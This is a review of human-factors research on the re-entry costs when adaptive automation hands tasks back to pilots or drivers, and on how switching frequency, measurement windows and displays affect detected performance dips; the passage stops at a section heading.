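# The cost of switching control between people and automation, and how often to switch

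## What a switch of control is and how its cost is measured

Adaptive automation takes over tasks from a person, or gives them back, while the work is going on. This person, called the operator, may be a pilot, a driver or an air traffic controller. In conventional, or static, automation, designers decide in advance which tasks the machine does, and the division stays the same for the whole flight or shift. In an adaptive system, the division can change when an outside event occurs, such as a hostile aircraft appearing on the radar, when there is a sign that the operator is overloaded, or when the operator presses a button.

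In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) gave six pilots three jobs to do at once in the shell of an aircraft cockpit. Each pilot used a stick to hold a drifting crosshair on a fixed target, which simulated keeping an aircraft on course. The pilot also balanced fuel between tanks and watched a panel of lights and gauges. At fixed times the software took over the tracking, so the pilot could attend to the other two jobs. When the software handed the tracking back, the pilot had to resume control of the crosshair in the middle of that work.

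Taking the task away from pilots can help when their performance is likely to drop. In a later flight simulation, *Implementing adaptive function allocation* (Scallen and Hancock, 2001) found that pilots' tracking predictably got worse when a surface target first appeared, and that adaptive automation countered the drop. Giving the task back can help even though the machine may track better than the pilot, because people who only watch automation for a long time become poor at noticing its faults, and a spell of manual work revives their attention. That benefit requires handovers, and *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) identifies these "hand-over" costs as the reason alternation is a problematic long-term strategy.

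### Switches and cycles

A switch is one change of control over a task, in either direction, so a single episode of automation involves two switches. The re-entry cost is the temporary loss of performance or awareness, or the extra workload, that a switch causes. It lasts seconds or minutes, unlike the slow fading of a skill that someone no longer practises. It can take the form of a mode error, in which the operator acts as if one party has control when the other has it. Scallen and colleagues tried to rule out mode errors by changing the tracking display's appearance whenever control switched. Other systems issue a takeover request, a signal for the operator to resume control. Some designs include a minimum dwell time, a period after a switch during which the system may not switch again.

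The study of how often to switch began largely with the US Navy. In the early 1990s its Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) programme paid for experiments at the Naval Air Warfare Center and two universities to give designers of fighter cockpits tested principles. One of its research topics was "cycles of automation", which Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, defined as how often automation goes on and off over a period of time.

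That definition covers only frequency, which is one of several things that can change with the schedule. Cycle length is the time from the start of one automated interval to the start of the next. A manual interval is a stretch in which the operator performs a task that is automated at other times. The manual share is the fraction of the cycle that the operator spends in control. The timelines below show one hour under four made-up schedules, each of which then repeats. Each letter stands for five minutes of automated (A) or manual (M) control.

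| Minutes automated / manual | One hour | Cycle length | Manual interval | Manual share | Switches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | AAMM AAMM AAMM | 20 min | 10 min | 50% | 6 |
| 30 / 30 | AAAAAA MMMMMM | 60 min | 30 min | 50% | 2 |
| 15 / 5 | AAAM AAAM AAAM | 20 min | 5 min | 25% | 6 |
| 50 / 10 | AAAAAAAAAA MM | 60 min | 10 min | 17% | 2 |

Suppose operators do better on the 30/30 schedule than on the 10/10 one. They had fewer interruptions, but they also had three times as long to settle into each spell of manual work, and the comparison cannot tell these explanations apart. Going from 10/10 to 15/5 keeps the number of switches and changes the other two quantities. Going from 10/10 to 50/10 keeps the manual interval, and now frequency and share move together. There is no way around this, because the manual share is just the manual interval divided by the cycle length. An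 experimenter can hold one of the three still, but can never vary one alone. (Several experiments together can separate them, if each holds a different one fixed.)

The AFAIC work defines a long cycle inconsistently. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) describes it as a long automated period, a short manual one and then another long automated period, but the accompanying diagram shows four manual blocks followed by four automated ones. In the diagram, the operator has manual control half the time in both long and short cycles, whereas the long cycle described in the text gives the operator control for much less of the time. That difference might matter as much as the number of switches.

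The experiments differ in the same way. For a short cycle, the programme's researchers alternated 10-minute blocks of manual and automated control. For a long cycle, they used 40 minutes of automation, 10 minutes of manual work and another 40 minutes of automation. The manual interval is 10 minutes in both, but the long cycle lasts 50 minutes instead of 20, which lowers the manual share from 50% to 20%.

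"Short" has no agreed meaning, and Morrison acknowledged that it depends on the task. Parasuraman and colleagues had called a 10-minute block short, but Scallen and colleagues thought 10 minutes far too long for a fighter pilot. They cited Gulf War reports that aircraft often spent less than 30 seconds over a target, during which pilots off-loaded everything except the weapon delivery. Their own automated intervals lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds, each followed by a manual interval of equal length. They call 15 seconds of automation plus 15 of manual control a 15-second cycle, although the full cycle lasts 30 seconds. A five-minute trial could hold ten of these cycles, or five complete cycles with 30-second intervals, or two with 60-second intervals. The manual share stayed at about half throughout, so switching frequency and interval length changed together.

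### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of this research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which Comstock and Arnegard (1992) wrote at NASA as a desktop simulation of the tasks a pilot has to do at the same time. People with no flying experience can learn it quickly, which is a large part of its appeal, and most participants in the early studies were not pilots. The AFAIC experiments dropped the original's radio task and kept three others, which Parasuraman and colleagues set up so that either the participant or the software could perform each one.

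In the tracking task a green circle drifts away from the centre of a window, and the operator pushes it back with a joystick. The score is the root mean square error, a kind of average distance from the centre that gives large misses extra weight:

error = √[ Σ(Δx² + (KΔy)²) / N ]

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, K corrects for the different horizontal and vertical resolution of the screen, and N is the number of samples. The program took ten samples a second, computed the error for each second and averaged the results over a 10-minute block. In automated mode the software disables the joystick and keeps the circle near the centre, with a slight jitter so that the display still looks active.

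In the system monitoring task, operators watch four engine gauges and press a key when a pointer goes out of range. They are scored on the percentage of faults they catch, the number of false alarms and their reaction time. Each 10-minute block had only four faults, and operators had 10 seconds to respond to each one before the gauge corrected itself.

Fuel management requires planning. The operator turns eight pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at 2,500 gallons each, while each tank loses 800 gallons a minute. Some of the pumps fail without warning. The score is again a root mean square error, measured in gallons from the target level over 30-second periods.

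These details determine what kind of re-entry cost an experiment can detect. Tracking is recorded continuously, so a lapse of a few seconds shows up in the data. Monitoring produces almost no data over so short a time. With four faults in 10 minutes, the 15 seconds after a switch have about a one in ten chance of containing a fault. Scallen and colleagues presented monitoring events much more often, two a minute, and still had too few to score the first 15 seconds after each handback.

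The battery is still in wide use. Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2024), in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, reviewed 19 studies that compared low and high workload on it, and the median time at one level of difficulty was 10 minutes. The NASA version they describe scores tracking every 15 seconds and fuel every 30 by default. A newer US Army version suits the study of switches better. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, built it to record every task about 20 times a second, and it can force a handover on the operator at a set time or when performance drops below a threshold.

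### Manual, automated, return to manual

In the basic experiment, the operator first does all the tasks by hand (M), then the software takes over one of them (A), and finally the operator does all of them by hand again (RM, for return to manual). Parasuraman and colleagues made each part 10 minutes long and had 24 volunteers, mostly students, complete the sequence four times.

Comparing M with A on the tasks that stay manual gives the benefit of automation, because it shows whether the operator does those tasks better with one job fewer. When the software ran either the gauges or the fuel, average tracking error fell from 124.3 to 104.5, a benefit of about 16%. The participants still had to supervise the automated task and keep a mental count of small irregularities that the experimenters had planted in it, and they reported about 40% of these. Without that duty, the experiment would have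 measured the effect of removing a task rather than automating it, since nobody in a real cockpit may ignore an automated system.

Comparing M with RM measures the cost of the switch. The operator does the same work in both, so a worse score in RM suggests that the automated interval harmed performance. Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator does a task after taking it back from automation. An automation deficit is manual performance that is worse after automation than before it. In this experiment, average tracking error fell from 135 before automation to 128 after it, and none of the scores showed a statistically reliable decline in performance.

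There are two reasons to be careful with a result like that. The first is that RM always comes after M, so improvement from practice can hide a small deficit. Parasuraman and colleagues had a control group that spent the middle 10 minutes on an unrelated reaction-time task, to separate the effect of automation from the effect of any interruption. This group could also have shown how much people improve without automation, but because the researchers saw no deficit, they did not compare the groups.

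The other reason, probably the more serious one, is dilution. If an operator's tracking error doubles for the first 15 seconds after a handback and then returns to normal, the average over a 10-minute block rises by only 2.5%. That rise is smaller than the improvement between M and RM, though the doubled error would be alarming in a cockpit. A 10-minute average can show that automation did no lasting harm to manual performance, but it is a poor measure of the moments just after the switch. To measure those, researchers have to score a short window separately, as Scallen and colleagues did with the first 15 seconds.

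### Measuring workload and awareness

A switch can also have a cost that doesn't appear in task scores, because operators may keep up their performance by working harder. Researchers usually check for this by asking them. With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, normally after a block ends. Each rating covers the whole block, so it dilutes the effect of a switch, as an average score does. Scallen and colleagues used a quicker method, in which pilots answered three questions about spare time, stress and mental effort on a three-point scale 15 seconds before the end of each trial. The original task battery pauses to display its rating scales. Vogl and colleagues replaced the pause with a slider from 1 to 10 that appears at set intervals, such as every 30 seconds, while the tasks continue,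 although this gives operators who may already be overloaded another small task.

Heart rate and pupil size can be measured without asking the person any questions, and both tend to rise with mental effort. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, compared high-stress with low-stress driving and found moderate increases of 0.42 standard deviations in heart rate and 0.46 in pupil diameter, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Pupils also react to light, and they do not always widen as a task gets harder. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* cites an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty and narrower when the game was easy or very hard.

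Heart rate can indicate mental load only if physical load stays roughly constant, according to *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field. A handback breaks that condition because someone who was sitting still now has to work a stick or a steering wheel. Researchers also measure heart rate variability, the unevenness of the time between beats, which tends to fall as workload rises. But the standard frequency analysis of it needs about five minutes of recording, while the cost of a switch may be over in 20 seconds. Radüntz, Mühlhausen and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiovascular Biomarkers’ Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment*, suspected that such differences in timescale are one reason measures of workload so often disagree.

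Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. In the fuel task, seeing that a pump is running is the first part, and working out from the tanks and the other pumps whether that is good or bad is the second. The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks questions about what was on it. Carmody and Gluckman, in a paper in Morrison's collection, did this with 16 volunteers on the task battery, stopping each run at some point between 15 and 30 minutes and asking separately about perception and meaning. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence for the validity of SAGAT than for any other method, but also found concerns about its usability. The main difficulty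 in using SAGAT to study switches is that each freeze captures a single moment. To follow awareness as it recovers after a handback, researchers have to freeze different runs at different delays, which takes many more runs than recording a joystick does.

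## What the operator has to rebuild when control comes back

Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019), in *Getting back into the loop*, give the example of a driver who hands control to an automated car at fairly low speed on a dry road, just before joining a motorway. The driver then looks at the scenery or reads email. By the time the car detects roadworks and asks the driver to take over, it has rained and the car is going faster than when the driver last steered.

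The driver has to notice the request to take over, find out what is happening on the road, recall the aims and rules of the task, get used to how the car steers, and catch up on anything overdue, such as a lane change before roadworks. These steps overlap because the car keeps moving and the driver must steer before finishing the rest. But they go wrong in different ways, and some take much longer than others.

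### Noticing that control has changed

An operator who misses the change cannot start on the other steps. A pilot who thinks the autopilot is holding the altitude has no reason to take the controls, so a mode error can last until the aircraft does something unexpected. People can also mistake one automatic mode for another. The human factors researcher Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a slope of 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree slope is a descent of about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

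A clear signal shortens this step, but processing the signal also takes time. *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a 2010 review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants repeated one task until a cue told them what to do next. They responded more slowly just after a cue, even when it told them to continue the same task. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching* (Yamaguchi and Swainson, 2025) concluded that the cost of a switch has at least two sources, one in processing the cue and one in performing the task. A system that repeatedly announces who has control may therefore slow the operator a little each time, even when nothing has changed.

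### Learning the present state

Operators who know they have control again still need to find out what happened to the task while the automation was running it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored expertise to make or recommend decisions. When the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, and these delays were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

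The loss may occur because people who watch a reliable machine stop paying attention or trust it too much, or because automation removes feedback that manual work provides. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Someone who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives and work out why one is better, but someone who watches a program choose can see the same information without using it. In the fuel task of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a passive operator might see that a pump is off but not know whether it failed or the software turned it off.

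If they are right, designers can shorten this step by leaving operators some of the decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic, partly for this reason.

### Recalling the rules

Each task has its own rules about what to look at and how to respond. Psychologists call a person's readiness to follow one set of rules a task set, and have studied how long people take to change it. In 1927 Jersild compared people who did one kind of sum throughout with people who alternated between adding 6 and subtracting 3. People take longer when they alternate in experiments like this, but having to keep two rules in mind could by itself slow them down.

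Rogers and Monsell (1995) avoided this problem in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*. They showed a letter and a digit together in one square of a two-by-two grid, and each new pair appeared in the next square clockwise. Participants judged whether the digit was odd or even in the top squares, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant in the bottom squares. They therefore alternated between two digit judgements and two letter judgements, keeping both rules in mind throughout. Although they always knew which task came next, they were slower and made more errors on the first judgement after each change than on the second.

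A longer pause between judgements gave participants time to prepare, and the cost of switching fell as the pause grew to 0.6 seconds. But a large cost remained after 1.2 seconds. The cost affected only the first judgement of the new task, and this was also true in a final experiment where the task changed after every fourth judgement.

Kiesel and colleagues point out that the pauses reduced the switch cost only when they were the same length throughout a block of trials. When Rogers and Monsell varied the length at random, the cost did not fall. The old task set should fade as much during a random pause as during a regular one, so Rogers and Monsell concluded that participants had used the regular pauses to prepare. An operator might also gain more from a warning that always comes the same number of seconds before the handback.

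Psychologists still disagree about why preparation doesn't remove the whole cost of switching. Rogers and Monsell argued that people cannot finish changing task sets until they see something to respond to. *Task switching* (Monsell, 2003) attributed the cost partly to traces of the old task set that carry over into the new task. De Jong, whose theory Kiesel and colleagues describe, thought that people prepare completely on some trials and not at all on others, so the average only looks like partial preparation. Paying people to respond quickly made them prepare on only slightly more trials. In one set of experiments, showing the cue for just 64 milliseconds greatly reduced the remaining cost and sometimes removed it, but another team used brief cues and still found a substantial cost.

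The disagreement matters for handovers because, if De Jong is right, the same warning will sometimes leave an operator fully ready and sometimes completely unready, and an average response time will hide the occasions when the operator was unready.

### Recalling the goals

Someone who remembers the rules of the fuel task may still have forgotten that they were about to refill the left tank. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed that people remember goals in the same way as other facts, and that goals fade like other memories. They gave each goal a level of activation:

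m = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the operator has brought the goal to mind and T is the time in seconds since they formed it. If an operator concentrates on a goal for two seconds and brings it to mind every tenth of a second, n is 20 and the activation is 2.65. If the operator then thinks only about other things, activation falls to 1.96 when the goal is 8 seconds old, 1.26 at 32 seconds and 0.57 at 128 seconds. Each fourfold increase in age lowers activation by the same 0.69, so the goal fades fastest at first.

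A goal directs behaviour only while it is more active than competing goals. Once newer goals become more active, the person needs a cue to bring the old one back, and the cue works only if they linked it to that goal before setting the goal aside. Altmann and Trafton tested this theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs and must often put one goal aside to pursue another. They did not test how the length of an interruption affects the time to resume.

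Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after 18 seconds away than after 6. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) tested a wider range of interruption lengths in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*. Students programmed a simulated video recorder for a few seconds at a time. In between, the recorder disappeared and they had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. The resumption lag, the time from the recorder's return to the first click, averaged 1.55 seconds in the first experiment. Without interruptions, students averaged 0.95 seconds between clicks, so each interruption added about 0.6 seconds.

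In a second experiment the interruptions lasted from 3 to 58 seconds, and this curve fitted the average lags closely:

lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(interruption in seconds)

That gives a lag of about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 after 13 seconds and 1.8 after 58. The researchers judged that the lag began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. This could explain why an earlier study found no effect of interruptions of 30 seconds or nearly three minutes. That study also used broad measures of performance, which can hide a delay of half a second.

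The lag also depended on what people did during the interruption. In a third experiment, it averaged 1.3 seconds for a group that looked at a blank screen, 1.6 for a group that tracked the aeroplane, and 1.8 for a group that listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. Each extra second of interruption added about 11 milliseconds to the lag with the blank screen and 39 with the letters, presumably because the letter task kept people from rehearsing the goal.

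The lag covers only the first action after an interruption. In the doctoral thesis *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, Monk found that the disruption continued after that action. But Monk and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Monk in which people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, perhaps because they began to rehearse their place in the task. If operators do the same, short cycles may cause less disruption per switch than the results for occasional interruptions suggest.

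Altmann and Trafton suggested teaching people to use the seconds between an alert and an interruption to choose a cue for later. An operator sets the manual task aside when the automation takes over, so the time to choose a cue is just before that. Ratwani (2008) cites experiments in which rehearsal and cues in the surroundings helped people retrieve their goals. But an automated task keeps changing during the interval, unlike the video recorder, which stayed as its users had left it. Even an operator who perfectly remembers the plan to refill the left tank may find that the software has already filled it.

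### Regaining the feel of the controls

To steer well, a driver needs to know how much the car will turn for a given movement of the steering wheel. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) changed this relationship in a real car while the driver was not steering. They altered the steering ratio (the angle of the steering wheel divided by the angle of the road wheels) to imitate a change of speed. The 22 drivers had to change lanes on a test track, according to R&D World's *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016).

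Drivers took a significant time to return to their earlier steering behaviour. In Popular Science's *New study*, co-author Lene Harbott explained that drivers with more sensitive steering swung the wheel back and forth more and overshot the first big manoeuvre. Knowing about the change did not prevent this. ISRAEL21c's *Steering an autonomous car may put you on road to disaster* reported that when the car drove them back to the start and the researchers restored the original steering, drivers had to adjust again and now turned the wheel too little. They had become used to the more sensitive steering.

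Changing the force needed to turn the wheel caused no such problem. Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, concluded from a series of these tests that drivers adapt their steering to the wheel's angle, not its resistance.

These drivers were alert and expected to steer, so the experiments separate the effect of altered handling from that of inattention. They also suggest that drivers have little difficulty with this step if the car handles as it did before. If the handling has changed, drivers have to relearn the steering by using it. A warning can't replace that practice, but slowing the car to the speed at which the driver last steered might help.

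Mole and colleagues add that steering depends on where drivers look, because to steer smoothly they need to see the road they will reach in the next second or two. In manual driving, they closely coordinate their eye and hand movements. A driver who has been reading email also has to restore this coordination.

### Clearing what has piled up

Work can build up during automation if the software leaves some undone, and after a handback while the operator is busy with the other steps. The time needed to catch up is the backlog divided by the difference between the rate at which the operator clears work and the rate at which more arrives.

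Suppose an operator in the fuel task concentrates on tracking for the first 30 seconds after a handback, and one main tank receives no fuel. The tank drains at 800 gallons a minute, so it is 400 gallons short by the time the operator attends to it. If the operator then turns on pumps that supply 1,000 gallons a minute, the tank gains only 200 a minute and takes two minutes to recover. The fuel score stays poor for those two minutes, even though the operator had the task under control after 30 seconds. A system can reduce this problem by handing back a task in good order, with no faults waiting, or by handing it back when little new work is arriving.

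### Why a handover takes longer than a laboratory switch

Rogers and Monsell's participants were slow for only one response after a switch. Atherton reports in *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars* that drivers have taken between 2 and 26 seconds to take over, even without an emergency. Recovery in other work can take minutes.

Forgotten goals probably do not explain the difference. If the curve from Monk and colleagues kept rising beyond the one minute they tested, the lag would be about 2.2 seconds after 10 minutes away and 2.6 seconds after an hour. Nearly a second of each lag is the normal time between clicks.

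The delay more likely comes from steps that laboratory switching experiments leave out. In the laboratory, the letter and digit on the screen tell the participant everything they need to know, the response keys always work the same way, and no work piles up during a pause. An operator taking back control may have to check several displays to learn the present state, make several manoeuvres to relearn the controls, and then work through a backlog. None of these experiments timed every step in the same handover, so we can only infer how long each step takes.

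The operator takes about the same time to notice the switch and change task sets however long the automation has been in control, and the time needed to recall a goal soon levels off. Shorter cycles therefore make these delays more frequent without making them much shorter. A one-second delay takes up 7% of a 15-second manual interval but less than 0.2% of a 10-minute one. Shorter cycles do limit any backlog and the time needed to learn the present state, both of which can keep growing as long as the situation keeps changing.

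### Whether watching the automation helps

An operator who keeps watching the automated task should have less to rebuild. They are more likely to notice a switch, they have a recent picture of the situation, and seeing the display reminds them of their goals. They may also spot problems before they pile up. A driver who watches the road, for example, is already looking where they need to look to steer, but they cannot learn how the wheel now responds just by watching.

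Endsley and Kiris blamed passive watching for the loss of awareness, which is a reason not to expect too much from monitoring. Monitoring also takes effort. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, argues that an automated task becomes an extra monitoring task. In his simulation, 12 pilots flew while software found and identified targets. They responded faster to instrument faults when they had to release the weapon themselves than when the software did that too. Hancock measured performance during automation, so his results do not show that releasing the weapon themselves would have made it easier for the pilots to take back the automated tasks.

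Stasch and Mack came closer to testing this in *When automation fails* (2025). They had 48 people use a newer version of the task battery, in which the automated tracking sometimes failed and participants had to take over. In some conditions, participants prioritized tracking, and a score after each trial rewarded them for moving their eyes between tasks less often. In the others, they treated all the tasks equally. Tracking error in the first two seconds after a takeover was lower when they prioritized tracking, but the difference was so small that both averages round to 0.07.

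It is also hard to attribute the improvement to watching, because participants who put tracking first would have tried harder at it after the takeover as well, and they tracked better during manual control in general. A cleaner test would vary how closely people watch during automation and give everyone the same priorities once control returns. The extra attention to tracking also hurt performance on the other tasks, with participants catching an average of 4.7 instrument faults instead of 5.4 and responding correctly to fewer radio calls.

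## How large the dip is and how long it lasts

Planned switches in a laboratory are fairly easy for the operator. The software works properly until it hands back control at a set time, and the operator has no emergency to deal with, unlike someone who takes over because the automation has failed. A dip in performance under these conditions is likely to be larger elsewhere, and finding no dip doesn't rule one out in an emergency.

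### The 1991 experiment

In their experiment with the task battery, Parasuraman and colleagues divided the 24 volunteers, none of them pilots, into four groups of six. In three groups, the software took over one task for the middle 10 minutes of each half-hour session. It took over tracking in one group, the gauges in another and the fuel in the third. The fourth group never had automation. After five minutes of practice, everyone did four sessions, two on each of two days.

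While the software ran one task, people did better on the others, by an average of 12.5% across four measures. Reaction times to gauge faults improved most, from 3.57 to 2.89 seconds, and fuel errors least, from 403 to 373 gallons. But the improvement was statistically reliable only in the first session. With practice, people got better at doing all three tasks by hand, while their scores during automation hardly changed, so the gap closed. The researchers suspected that people needed specific training in supervising an automated task as well as practice. Experienced operators may therefore gain little from each automated interval and still have to recover from it, which affects how often to switch.

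After the software handed the task back, three of the four average scores were better than before automation.

| Measure | Manual | Return to manual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.39 | 127.85 | 5.6% better |
| Reaction time to gauge faults | 3.79 s | 3.47 s | 8.4% better |
| Gauge faults caught | 86.20% | 83.07% | 3.6% worse |
| Fuel error | 464.44 gal | 442.85 gal | 4.6% better |

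None of these differences was statistically reliable, and the average change was an improvement of 3.75%. Only the share of faults caught got worse, by the equivalent of about half a fault per person over all four sessions. Earlier experiments had found deficits mainly in tracking and other motor tasks, so the tracking result was encouraging. The researchers thought that if others confirmed the lack of a deficit, it would favour adaptive over static automation.

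### What a 10-minute average can miss

People improved reliably over the four sessions on all four measures, so practice probably also explains part of the improvement within each session and may hide a modest cost. (Tiredness at the end of the half-hour would have had the opposite effect.)

The main report should not have skipped the comparison with the group that never had automation just because no deficit was visible. If that group had improved by 10% and the others by only 5%, automation could have reduced the others' improvement.

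In a shorter report on the same experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues do compare the automation groups' manual and return scores with those of the group without automation, and report no significant difference. They give no figures, and with six people in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. They also word their conclusion more carefully there, as no evidence of a "sustained" cost.

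The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how large a drop in performance the experiment could have missed. For tracking, the 95% range for the change runs from about 15 units better to less than half a unit worse, so any drop in average performance was probably small, unless practice masked it. The fuel result is much less certain because people's scores varied widely. Its range runs from 66 gallons better to 23 gallons worse, so error could have increased by about 5%. A fuel error that doubled for the first 30 seconds would have produced an increase of that size.

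The same arithmetic works for any brief dip in performance. If an error score rises by a fraction d for t seconds, the rise in its average over the T seconds after the switch is:

rise in average = d × t / T

A 50% rise that lasts 30 seconds adds 0.5 × 30 / 600, or 2.5%, to a 10-minute average. Averaging over a shorter period makes the rise easier to see.

| Time averaged after the switch | Rise in the average |
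|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% |
| 1 minute | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 5% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% |

A 25% rise lasting one minute would add 2.5% to the 10-minute average, as would a 2.5% rise lasting all 10 minutes. So even if Parasuraman and colleagues had found a reliable 2.5% increase, they could not have told whether the dip was short and deep or long and shallow.

Their comparison of manual and return scores also dilutes any dip in performance because each score is an average over the groups. At most a third of the people whose tracking scores were averaged had given up tracking and taken it back. The rest had tracked by hand throughout, except for the group that spent the middle 10 minutes on an unrelated task. If only the people who took tracking back had the 2.5% rise, the overall average would rise by less than 1%. The researchers also plotted each group separately and saw no consistent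 decline, but those plots used 10-minute averages too.

The researchers did have second-by-second tracking scores, which would have allowed a closer look at the moments after a handback.

### The first decision after a handback

In *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) of the US Naval Research Laboratory compared how quickly people made their first decision after a handback with how quickly they made their seventh, about a minute later.

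Twenty members of the laboratory's staff, two of them licensed pilots, used a joystick to keep a gunsight on an enemy aircraft. They also had to judge whether other aircraft and missile sites were hostile or neutral. If the system had already coloured a target red or blue, they only had to confirm it. Amber targets took more thought. For example, a fighter was hostile if it kept a constant bearing, and a missile site was hostile if its range covered the person's own aircraft. The software took over these judgements whenever the enemy aircraft became harder to follow, and gave them back when tracking became easier.

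The researchers built four displays for the judgement task and gave each to five people. The targets appeared either as symbols on a radar-like map or as rows in a table, and people responded with either a touchscreen or a keypad. The first decision was as fast as the seventh with the map and touchscreen, but clearly slower with the map and keypad or the table and touchscreen. People who had the table and keypad were slow on both decisions, and further analysis suggested that they might still have trouble after a minute when many targets arrived at once. The difference between the first and seventh decisions understates how badly this display worked, because people had not recovered by the seventh.

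When the researchers averaged all the decisions, they found no reliable difference between the displays in speed or accuracy. People with the slower displays had caught up during the fourth to sixth targets, which arrived less often. A designer who looked only at the averages would conclude that the choice of display made no difference.

The size of the dip also depended on the kind of decision. For amber targets, people lost more time after a handback with the table than with the map. To judge a fighter from the table, they had to watch whether a number was changing, while on the map they could see the aircraft move. For red and blue targets the table was better, probably because people could read the one piece of information they needed without interpreting the rest of the scene.

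Just after people took back the judgements, those with the touchscreen tracked the enemy aircraft worse than those with the keypad, even though they had controlled the tracking throughout. The researchers thought that pointing at the screen interfered with using the joystick because both require aimed hand movements. Experimenters can miss this kind of cost if they score only the task that the operator takes back.

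The first decisions after each handback may have been slow for reasons other than the automation. The researchers compared them with later decisions, not with decisions before the automation took over, and people may be slow at the start of any stretch of work. Tracking also became easier at each handback, so people made their first decision just after a spell of hard tracking. Everyone had the same schedule, so these factors do not explain why results differed between displays.

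People with the map may have been quicker partly because they could tell when a handback was coming. More targets appeared shortly before each handback, and people with the map noticed this pattern while people with the table did not. Those with the map also felt more aware of the situation when the automation ended.

The groups were also small, with five people per display. Twelve of the 20 participants came back four months later, and the differences between the displays were statistically reliable among them. The study is good evidence that performance can dip at re-entry without affecting the overall average, and that a well-chosen display can remove most of the dip. It is weaker evidence of how large the dip is in general.

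### Effort after a switch

In the doctoral dissertation *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, written at the Naval Postgraduate School, Rowan (2023) looked for the extra effort that task scores can hide. In the third of its three studies, 40 people, nearly all serving in the military, used a later NASA version of the task battery that included the radio task. They trained for an hour and came back within 72 hours for a single 20-minute run, in which the set-up changed at 5, 10 and 15 minutes. An eye tracker recorded their pupil size throughout.

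Rowan compared average pupil size before and after each switch, using time windows of different lengths. The table gives each comparison's p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the switch had no effect.

| Time averaged on each side of the switch | Left pupil | Right pupil |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 15 seconds | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 30 seconds | 0.01 | 0.006 |
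| 60 seconds | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 90 seconds | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 120 seconds | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Both pupils were reliably larger after a switch in the 5-, 15- and 30-second windows, but not in longer ones. Rowan concluded that a switch can raise workload for up to 30 seconds.

The data can't establish the duration that precisely, because each window contains all the shorter ones. If people's pupils were larger for only the first 15 seconds, the 30-second average would still show half of the difference and the 60-second average a quarter of it. The p-values of 0.08 and 0.10 also don't show that pupils had returned to normal within a minute. To find out when the effect ended, Rowan would have had to compare separate periods after the switch, such as 30 to 60 seconds, with the period before the switch. The safer conclusion is that effort rose within the first five seconds and that the rise was too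 small or too brief to detect in an average over a full minute.

Rowan does not report how much participants' pupils widened after a switch. For comparison, their pupils were about 0.05 millimetres, or 1.5%, wider in the five seconds after a radio message than in the five seconds before it.

The analysis also combines switches in which people took tracking back with switches in which they gave it up. Recovery from a handback could therefore be longer or shorter than the average.

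#### Changes in task load

Task load also changed during these runs, with 3 radio messages and 1 pump failure under low load and 12 messages and 10 failures under high load. Each person did all four combinations of low or high load with manual or automated tracking, for five minutes each.

Load could change only at the 5-minute marks, and according to Rowan's description of the model, tracking switched between the person and the automation at all three. To fit in all four combinations of load and control, load would have had to change with control at one or two of those switches. Some of the extra effort could therefore have been a response to the new load.

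Load is probably not the whole explanation. The groups went through the combinations in different orders, so increases and decreases in load should roughly balance. Rowan also included the level of load in the statistical model and found no reliable effect of it on pupil size in any of these windows. But people may need extra effort to adjust to any change in load, even a decrease. An analysis of only the switches where load stayed the same would give a clearer answer.

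#### Scores and ratings

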